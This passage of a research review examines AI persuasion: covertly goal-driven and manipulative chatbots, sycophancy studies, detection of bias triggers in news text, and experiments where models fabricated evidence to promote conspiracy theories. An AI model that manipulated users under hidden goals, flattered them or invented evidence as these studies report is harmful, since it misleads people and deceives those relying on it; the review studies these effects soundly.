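Health supplements are the exception, with a gap of 14 points between the two versions. On this topic, the version with only a hidden goal was no more persuasive than the cards, and participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation duller. The instruction to manipulate may have helped mainly by making the model livelier, but nobody counted techniques in the health conversations, so the data are not enough to tell whether it did.

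People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or sowed doubt about other people and institutions. The model may have turned to guilt because someone was already refusing to change their mind, so the result doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also did not correct these results for the number of tests they ran, and the model that identified the techniques was right in 95% of clear cases but only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

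Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to commit money even though the conversations strengthened fewer of their beliefs. Results from one country therefore do not reliably predict results in another. Simulated users do not reliably stand in for real people either. Without explicit steering, 22.3% of replies to simulated users were manipulative, compared with 8.8% of replies to real participants. This is a reason for caution about the April 2026 audit, which used only simulated users.

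These experiments show that a model with a covert goal can persuade people, but not that the people ended up worse off, since neither fund was the wrong choice and neither side of a policy debate was harmful.

A cleaner test would assign one technique at a time, as an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) did. The researchers asked 1,186 Americans to imagine saying goodbye to an AI companion, then showed each a randomly chosen farewell. It was either ordinary or used a single manipulative tactic, such as playing on the fear of missing out. Participants then reported whether they felt manipulated and whether they would stop using the app. Their stated plans about an imaginary app are weak evidence of whether a tactic would keep them in a real conversation they meant to leave.

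### Flattery

Models can also reinforce a bias without having a hidden goal or trying to persuade. The clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users too readily. This can easily reinforce confirmation bias. For example, people asking for advice about a quarrel usually make their own view clear in the first message, and a sycophantic model can then agree with it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 models, replies to general requests for advice endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they did. The models told these people they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

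Two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people tested the effects of flattery. In one, participants read about an invented dispute and saw a reply that either took the user's side or disagreed. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as flattering as commercial models or not flattering.

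After discussing their own conflict, people who used the flattering chatbot felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the invented dispute were two to three times as large, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality and trusted the model more.

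The study randomly assigned people to a more or less agreeable chatbot, so the difference between the groups was caused by how much the chatbot agreed with them. The size of the harm is less certain, because both groups talked to an AI and some of the gap may come from the less agreeable chatbot persuading people that they had been unfair. A third group that only thought about the conflict for a few minutes would have shown how much each chatbot contributed.

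It is also debatable how much of this is confirmation bias. If a neutral friend hears about a quarrel and takes my side, I have some reason to feel more confident. The mistake is to treat a chatbot as neutral when it would probably have agreed with the other person too. Missing information may also play a part. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Someone who never hears the other side can become overconfident without interpreting anything in a biased way.

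This result can arise without any developer intending it, because companies train models partly on users' ratings, and people in these experiments preferred the flattering replies. The April 2026 audit found encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, which may have a similar origin. Some of that encouragement is surely appropriate, though, since people asking about depression often need it.

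### Biases, information and hidden goals

Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden goals alone are enough to cause harm. This is a convincing warning about misuse, because it means a company could steer its customers without knowing any psychology. But it does not explain what happens in the customers' minds, because a goal determines only which side the model takes and which facts it leaves out. The model can pursue that goal with sound arguments, lies or emotional pressure.

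Leaving out facts may be the most important of these methods and the hardest to classify. An assistant that recommends the subscription tracker can truthfully praise its low price and never mention the monthly fee. A buyer who chooses it may be reasoning well from what she knows. Searching the conversation for bias triggers would not reveal the omitted fee.

When researchers have told models to use techniques that might exploit biases, the gains in persuasion have been small or negative. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British politics, for example, models told to use stories or appeal to what other people think were slightly less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while models told to use facts were more persuasive. In the DeepMind policy conversations, manipulative techniques seem to have added only 1.5 points.

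Both sets of experiments tested techniques that a researcher had named in advance, so they may have missed other ways in which biases matter more. For example, people may assume that a polite assistant is on their side, a mental shortcut that is reasonable for someone who has mostly had good advice from chatbots. This assumption would explain why so many of Sabour and colleagues' participants found an assistant helpful while it steered them towards a product that probably did not exist.

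The classic biases may work differently in conversation, because psychologists established them largely with isolated questions. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tests whether the framing effect and the status quo effect (a preference for leaving things as they are) appear in chats at all. An experiment on persuasion could go further by giving every shopper the same facts about a product, adding a vivid story for a random half, and telling a separately chosen random half that the assistant earns a commission. If the story changed what people bought, that would be good evidence of a bias. If the disclosure made the larger difference, misplaced trust would be the better explanation.

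Current evidence that cognitive biases explain a model's persuasiveness is strongest for flattery, though missing information may also contribute there. The evidence suggests that fear, guilt and social pressure add only a little to the effect of a one-sided argument. If a company banned those techniques but let its assistant hide whose interests it served, most of the danger would probably remain.

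## Detecting cognitive biases in text

A language model that can write a biasing passage might also be able to spot one. A reader could then paste in a news article or a chatbot's reply and see which parts to check. Researchers have reported results ranging from almost 100% accuracy to scores less than half those of trained people. Much of the difference comes from what they asked the models to find and how they checked the answers.

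### Fallacies, techniques, biases and triggers

Suppose a newspaper column begins with a pensioner whose heat pump failed on the coldest night of January, and concludes that heat pumps are "overpriced junk". A logic teacher would object to the fallacy of generalising from one case, and a propaganda researcher would label "overpriced junk" as loaded language. The columnist may also be biased, if the pensioner's story made breakdowns seem more common to him than they are. The text alone doesn't show whether this happened, because he may know the true failure rate and have picked the story for effect. The story is also a bias trigger, since it may make readers overestimate how common breakdowns are. It could do this even if the columnist drew no conclusion and so committed no fallacy.

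Most earlier datasets cover fallacies or propaganda techniques. In 2022, Jin and colleagues published 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) describes them as brief dialogues and short statements with simple sentences, intended for teaching. Most came from quiz websites, according to *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024). Quiz examples are easier than real arguments because each was written to illustrate one mistake. Jin and colleagues also collected 1,079 examples from news articles about climate change.

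In *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) came closer to ordinary writing by paying 143 people to comment on news articles, with a language model helping them draft. Many of the comments contained a chosen fallacy. Small models trained on these comments detected fallacies with an F1 score of 0.86, ahead of the large models of the time. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But the test comments came from the same writers and drafting tool as the training comments, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Another obstacle, noted in *MAFALDA* (2023), is that datasets cover different fallacies, sometimes with no overlap.

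Propaganda research has paid more attention to where a technique occurs. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) describes a 2019 dataset that marks 18 techniques in specific passages, and a 2020 competition that made finding the passage and naming the technique separate tasks. SemEval-2023, a later competition in the same series, extended the list to 23 persuasion techniques and covered nine languages. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), large language models given no training examples performed only moderately on single sentences in every language.

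### Nine triggers in fifty articles

None of these datasets records how a passage might bias its reader, so Fettach and De Bie built one that does, BAIT (Bias Annotation In Text, October 2026). It covers nine triggers.

| Trigger | What the passage must do | Articles, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory truth | Repeat a claim, so that familiarity makes it seem true | 45 |
| Negativity bias | Give harm or loss more weight than the facts support | 23 |
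| Authority bias | Offer a credential in place of evidence | 19 |
| Illusory correlation | Link two events without good grounds | 16 |
| Stereotyping | Attribute fixed traits to members of a group | 14 |
| Hindsight bias | Present an outcome as having been obvious beforehand | 11 |
| Bandwagon effect | Use popularity as a reason for belief | 7 |
| Identifiable victim effect | Let one person's story stand in for wider evidence | 7 |
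| Declinism | Compare the present with an idealised past, leaving out that past's problems | 6 |

Two annotators, one trained in psychology and the other in linguistics, independently read 50 English news articles on subjects such as COVID-19 and migration. They recorded which triggers each article contained, then marked the shortest passage containing each one. Fettach reviewed every label and produced a final set of 398 triggers, with none in four of the articles.

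The articles came from the SemEval-2023 collection, so their trigger labels can be compared with its persuasion technique labels. The two sets overlap surprisingly little. Of the articles with technique labels, 12 contained an authority trigger, but only three of these were also labelled as containing an appeal to authority.

### Measuring agreement

Two people who label the same articles will sometimes agree by luck, especially about something rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In BAIT, one annotator found the bandwagon effect in three of the 50 articles and the other found it in four. They gave the same answer on 45 articles, a raw agreement of 0.90. If each had marked articles at random at those rates, both would have marked the same article 0.5% of the time (0.06 × 0.08) and both would have left it unmarked 86.5% of the time (0.94 × 0.92), so chance agreement is 0.87. Kappa is the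 agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

(0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure is reasonable because nearly all the agreement concerned articles in which neither annotator saw the trigger. The two annotators made seven marks in total, five of them on articles the other had left unmarked, so they agreed that the trigger was present in only one article. Across all nine triggers, kappa averaged 0.53.

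Kappa doesn't suit the marking of passages, since there is no fixed list of passages that an annotator could have marked and didn't. Fettach and De Bie use F1 instead, which is twice the amount that two people both marked, divided by the total that each marked. Say one annotator marks "A leading engineer" and the other marks "A leading engineer says the bridge is unsafe". The first passage has three words, the second has eight, and they share three:

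2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 8) = 0.55.

BAIT's annotators averaged 0.50 on this measure, which is moderate agreement for trained people and limits how well a model can be expected to do.

Fettach and De Bie used the same formula to score the models on whole triggers. They counted a trigger as found if its overlap with the annotated one, measured in characters, was at least 0.5. The two engineer passages would pass, with an overlap of 0.58, so a model could get the boundaries somewhat wrong and still receive credit.

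### How the models did

Fettach and De Bie tested three American models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5), two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3) and one French model (Mistral Medium 3.5). Each model received short definitions of the triggers, then zero, three or ten annotated examples, and then an article. The table shows the range of scores across the six models and the score of one annotator against the other.

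| Task | No examples | Ten examples | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the triggers in an article (F1) | 0.45–0.62 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.745 |
| Naming exactly the right set | 0–7% | 5–13% | 36% |
| Locating the triggers (F1) | 0.06–0.15 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.50 |

With ten examples, the models came close to the annotators at naming triggers. That is less impressive than it looks, because some triggers are so common that guessing works well. Consider a program that reported the four most common triggers for every article without reading any of them. It would make 200 reports, of which 103 would be right, and the final labels contain 148 cases in which an article has a given trigger. Its F1 would be

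2 × 103 ÷ (200 + 148) = 0.59,

about as good as a typical model without examples. This program has the advantage of knowing in advance which triggers are common. Still, the models did recognise something. When Fettach and De Bie left out illusory truth, which is in almost every article, models with ten examples scored 0.55 to 0.60, while the best program of this kind would get about 0.48.

The models did much worse at locating the triggers. Having to group all the repetitions of one claim into a single trigger made the task harder, but it can't be the main reason. On a simpler measure that ignores grouping and counts only characters, the best model scored 0.28 and the annotators 0.57. The models' answers also varied between runs. Over three runs with identical instructions, each model returned exactly the same triggers for between one and nine of the 50 articles.

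### Mistaking the cue for the trigger

One of the four articles without triggers attributes a factual claim to a public health agency. All six models marked that sentence as authority bias and a report of a death toll as negativity bias. Neither passage meets BAIT's conditions, because the article cites the agency as the source of a fact and states the death toll without dwelling on it. The models seem to have reacted to an institution's name and to bad news.

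The models overused three triggers throughout the collection. Given ten examples, they found negativity bias in 39 articles on average, compared with 23 in the final labels, and authority bias in 30 instead of 19. The third was declinism, whose obvious cue is a mention of the past. Only 9% of the passages they marked for these three triggers matched an annotated passage, compared with 27% for the other six. Some of the rest were near misses, but 61% were in text that no annotator had marked for any trigger.

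To check whether cues were responsible, Fettach and De Bie searched these unmarked passages for telltale words. For authority bias, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. Such a detector would often flag careful reporting, since careful reporters name their sources.

The models had less guidance than the annotators. Their one-line definition of declinism, for example, left out the condition that the idealised picture of the past must omit its problems. They also ran without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Better instructions might remove some of these errors, but the models overused the authority bias trigger even though its definition included the main condition, that a claim should rest on authority "beyond what the evidence supports".

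### Why other studies report higher scores

Jaidka and Ahmed report much better agreement for their labels of the covert AI comments on Reddit, but on a much easier test. Their detector, a Llama model, agreed with one annotator at a kappa of 0.895 and with the other at 0.920.

The model first labelled 400 examples, 50 for each of eight biases, and the annotators then judged whether its labels were right. Their objections revealed recurring mistakes, such as labelling a writer as biased for describing somebody else's bias. Jaidka and Ahmed rewrote the instructions to prevent these mistakes and tested the new version on the same 400 examples. The model had at first had the most trouble marking the right passage for attribute substitution, but that category ended with a perfect kappa of 1. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that these results are an upper bound on how well the model would do with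 new comments.

Judging a label is also easier than producing one. An annotator who sees "availability" beside a sentence only has to decide whether the label is defensible, and may well accept it in unclear cases. This could explain why the model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.835). BAIT's annotators did not see a model's answers and had to search each article themselves.

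The two projects also had different tasks. Jaidka and Ahmed mostly labelled faults in the writer's reasoning, while BAIT's annotators labelled likely effects on the reader. The F1 of 0.2 on the second task therefore doesn't contradict the kappa of 0.9 on the first, but it does make the percentages for individual biases in the Reddit comments less certain than the kappas suggest.

*Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Lemieux, Behr and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claims. It reports that Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, recognised six patterns with 96% to 100% accuracy when given detailed instructions. Only some of the six are cognitive biases in the usual sense. Circular reasoning and the straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's view to make it easier to refute) are fallacies.

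Here too, annotators reviewed answers the model had already given. A second round used 2,160 additional texts, so that the model was not tested on the examples used to refine it, and accuracy was at least 99% for every pattern. But most of those texts contained no bias, which makes accuracy a poor measure. If 900 of 1,000 texts are free of bias, a detector that always answers "no bias" is 90% accurate, yet it finds no biased texts and has a kappa of zero. Lemieux and colleagues report neither kappa nor F1, so readers cannot tell how many of the biased texts their system caught. They also claim to have outperformed an earlier system, but they compare their accuracy with its F1 scores, which are a different measure.

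The detailed instructions probably helped. For circular reasoning, the system was right on all 373 texts, while Mixtral with a basic prompt was right on 209 and a larger Llama model on 150. Since most texts were unbiased, the Llama model must have failed to recognize many of them as such. The instructions may therefore have worked mainly by preventing false alarms, which would be useful but far short of near-perfect detection.

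### Models have biases too

A detector may also share the biases it is meant to detect. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on variations of 220 decision problems written with psychologists, and collected more than 2.8 million responses. One kind of problem offers a choice between two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the wording makes the second sound better.

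The share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small Qwen model. Software inferred each answer from the wording of a free-form reply, so it will have misread some. Larger models were generally less biased, though the gains slowed beyond about 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character.

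Pointing out a bias did not always stop a model from showing it. Knipper and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, whether a photographer was more likely to be the casually dressed Benjamin or the formally dressed James, with "either" as a third option. The model replied that clothing has no definitive link to profession, but still chose Benjamin.

A model that shows cognitive biases may still be good at detecting them in text. People often notice mistakes in others that they make themselves. Knipper and colleagues did not ask their models to find biases in text. Models also resist some biases well. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, they did better than people on a standard test of confirmation bias in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, though they showed availability effects when judging how common words were.

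Some biases could distort detection more directly. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models picked the first option in about 78% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. In BAIT, the models overused negativity bias, which the prompt always listed second, and underused hindsight bias, which it always listed last. The order may have contributed, although it wouldn't explain why they also overused declinism, which was sixth. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test this.

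Warning a model about its biases does not reliably correct them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, prompts designed to reduce bias greatly weakened the preference for the first option but made judgments about probabilities and decisions slightly less accurate. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that giving models the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work on how people weigh gains and losses reduced rational answers by about 29%. Giving BAIT's models the full annotation guide might help them, but these results are a reason to test it first.

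### Do people judge better with AI help?

Even an imperfect detector could be useful if it improved people's judgment. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. Some answered a series of problems alone, and others had to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini before answering.

One problem tested the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. In it, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Among people working alone, those who had paid a non-refundable £300 kept the hotel room 29 percentage points more often than those who had paid £30. With the assistant, the gap was 16 points. The assistant also reduced outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it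 turned out. After one unlucky trip on the better of two routes to an airport, people working alone were 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route than after a smooth trip. With the assistant, the difference was 10 points.

The largest improvement was for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Raising a random number from 100 to 50,000 increased the median estimate of daily births in the United States by about 24,000 among people working alone and by about 2,000 among those with the assistant. But the assistant could supply the actual figure, roughly 9,900, so participants may have looked it up without reasoning any better.

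The assistant made one bias worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one. The decoy had no clear effect on people working alone, but it led more of those using the assistant to choose the expensive subscription. In BIT's own trials, the assistant could explain what the decoy was for and then recommend the option it was there to promote, just as Gemma named the bias with the photographer and still followed it.

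Dropouts make all these results less certain. Among the people working alone, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the assistant. If impatient people left, the remaining participants may have been more careful to begin with.

The benefit also disappeared when people no longer had the assistant. BIT gave everyone new sunk cost and decoy problems to solve without AI and found no significant differences between the groups. MIT Media Lab researchers found something similar in a month-long study of 67 people. A chatbot helped participants spot misinformation while they were using it, but they did not necessarily get better at spotting it on their own, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

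Training people to find bias has had slightly better results. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, showed 470 people 23 news sentences and asked whether each was biased. One group saw highlights on the sentences that experts had called biased, another saw highlights chosen by a language model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without highlights.

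On the new sentences, people trained with the experts' highlights did 0.25 standard deviations better than the control group. Those trained with the model's highlights did 0.21 standard deviations better, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The two kinds of highlight may be about equally good for training, but the evidence for the model's is weaker. In a second experiment, with 846 people, highlighting the biased phrases worked best. This is a problem for automatic detectors, because BAIT's models did worst at marking exact passages.

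An assistant could also rewrite a biased text instead of labelling it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on headlines. Only the more thorough rewriting made readers more receptive to the other side. Models simulating the readers greatly overestimated how much the rewriting would reduce perceived bias, so a developer can't rely on simulated readers to check that a rewrite works.

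Rewriting can introduce bias as well. Language models tend to make product reviews more positive when summarising them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy after reading such a summary than after reading the original review. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) describes a similar influence in an experiment by Glickman and Sharot. People became more biased in their own judgments after using a generative system that over-represented white men as financial managers.

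### What a detector can be trusted to do

For now, editors can trust a language model to suggest passages to check, as long as they expect many of the suggestions to be wrong. An editor could use one to look for claims that an article repeats without support, or for experts it quotes without giving their evidence. The editor would still have to read the surrounding text, because whether a quotation counts as a trigger for a cognitive bias may depend on evidence several paragraphs away.

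Current evidence does not support showing the warnings directly to readers or ranking newspapers by how many triggers a model finds. A newspaper that cites more institutions and covers more disasters could look more manipulative only because it contains more cues. Researchers comparing large collections of text should first have people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, then report how many triggers the model missed and how many it flagged wrongly.

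A text may also still be harmful when a detector finds no biases in it. To catch an omission such as the fitness tracker's monthly fee, a detector would have to check the text against outside information.

Even perfect agreement with BAIT's annotators would show only that a model shares their view of what is likely to bias a reader. Fettach and De Bie suggest testing the triggers on readers. Half the participants could read an article as published and the other half a version with the same facts but without one trigger, and both groups could then estimate the risk it describes. A difference between their estimates would show that the trigger had an effect, and researchers could then judge detectors by whether they find the passages that change people's minds.

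## Whether persuasive power favours the truth

Readers who can't rely on software to flag misleading passages might still be fairly safe if true positions were easier to argue for than false ones. A model defending a true claim can draw on more real measurements, documents and witnesses than a model defending a false one, and people tend to respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. Since language models have made arguments very easy to produce, the side with the better arguments, usually the one that is right, should win.

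The opposing argument is that listeners respond to whatever looks like evidence. A model can invent a document as easily as it can cite a real one, and few people stop a conversation to check. Unlike an honest persuader, a dishonest one can make up whichever facts would be most convincing, so false positions might persuade people as well as true ones, or better.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out and tested both arguments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Much of the hopeful argument's appeal comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

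### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as those for certainty and control. If that were the whole explanation, facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because they presented facts that were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons.

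The researchers ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points relative to the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and treated participants' belief fell by about a fifth from its initial level. More than a quarter of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect in the second experiment was 12.3 points. At a follow-up two months after the first experiment, treated participants' belief was almost the same as it had been right after the conversation. Even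 if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

GPT-4 Turbo seems to have done this honestly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The effect also does not depend on people trusting a machine to be neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also appears when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI.

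These results show that accurate arguments can change even entrenched beliefs. They can't show that truth has an advantage, because no participant talked with a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues called the comparison between true and false content a key open question.

### Arguing for the theory

The 2026 study made that comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, so their belief could rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

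The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The second used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment, and the intervals allow for an average advantage for truth of at most 1 point in the first and 3.6 in the second.

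The study had no control group, so these figures are changes from before to after the conversation. Most of the change in 2026 must still have come from the conversations, because control participants' belief in the 2024 experiments fell by only 1% and 3% of its starting level.

One difference favoured the truth but doesn't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A model promoting a theory more often persuaded people that it might be true, while one arguing against a theory more often persuaded people to drop it altogether.

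Participants nonetheless preferred the misleading model. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength, against 3.8 for the honest model's, and found them more informative and less adversarial. Trust in AI also rose slightly more with the misleading model. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims feel more informative, and that a model arguing for a theory agrees with something the participant already half believed.

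### Correcting the false claims

After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have given them false information, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and raised their confidence to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

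So people can recover from a false argument, at least when a correction comes within minutes and begins by admitting the deception. Few victims of a real campaign would get either. The recovery may also have been incomplete, since people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those who heard a false case and then its correction. This comparison is rough because the correction addressed particular false claims, not the whole theory.

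### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims among those it made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against one was 11.0 points, statistically no different from before.

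Part of this drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it began to lay out accurate information. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average effect in the remaining conversations must therefore have been about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

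On this rough calculation, the model's failure to promote the theory explains a little over 3 points of the 7-point drop, and weaker persuasion when it complied explains about 4. Costello and colleagues give more weight to the first explanation. Both figures come from comparing separately recruited groups, and the researchers treat the third experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister it.

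An effect of 7.8 points is still substantial for a model that was mostly telling the truth. As with the fitness tracker's unmentioned fee, a persuader can mislead with true statements, which is known as paltering. Suppose there is a rumour that a council poisoned a lake to buy the surrounding land cheaply. A model could truthfully say that the fish died in July, that the council bought two fields in September and that the minutes of one meeting are missing, but leave out that a heatwave killed fish in every lake in the county. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find them all true.

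Lies may not have been necessary to persuade people, even when GPT-4o was free to use them. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average. The experiment did not randomize accuracy, so those conversations may have concerned theories with more suggestive facts behind them. But the finding suggests that the accuracy instruction did more than remove false statements, perhaps by also making GPT-4o supply context that weakened its own case.

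### Four newer models

The fourth experiment tested four more advanced models with their ordinary safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
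| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to mislead people, but it openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people came away better informed. The other three models were effective at both promoting and refuting theories. When they argued against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories than at refuting them, while Gemini was clearly better at refuting.

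Of the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that more false claims made a model more persuasive. The companies' safeguards differed far more than the models' persuasive ability did.

### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts were imaginary because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories online.

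Truth had a clear advantage here. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for the theory, supportive posts rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would publish as arguing for one. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 to 1, but that figure includes conversations with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote.

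Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits their finding that the asymmetry was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. If so, the advantage may belong more to respectable opinions than to true ones, since someone newly convinced of a true but disreputable claim might also keep quiet to protect their reputation.

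### More persuasive and less accurate

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers gave models permission to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of British politics instead measured how accurate models were when their aim was only to persuade. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. For example, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower for this version than for the less persuasive version from August 2024. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while fine-tuning them on good conversations raised it by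 4.9 points and left persuasion almost unchanged. In the combinations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A lower share of accurate claims doesn't mean that listeners heard fewer of them. If GPT-4o makes roughly 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and 10 without it, the true ones come to

25 × 0.62 = 15.5 with the instruction, and 10 × 0.78 = 7.8 without it.

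False claims rise from 2.2 to 9.5. A listener would hear twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones, and would have no way to tell them apart.

The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the models persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

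Larger models were not always more accurate either. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as a small Llama model and 13 percentage points more often than the much older GPT-3.5. In the 2026 experiments against expert persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

### What listeners can judge

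Those 2026 experiments also tested whether accuracy matters to the listener. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. That gap alone is weak evidence, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts tend to rise together.

The participants' own ratings are better evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether the persuader had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims also did as much as accurate ones to make people feel they had learned a lot. Errors in the automatic fact-checking would weaken the correlation somewhat, but they are very unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

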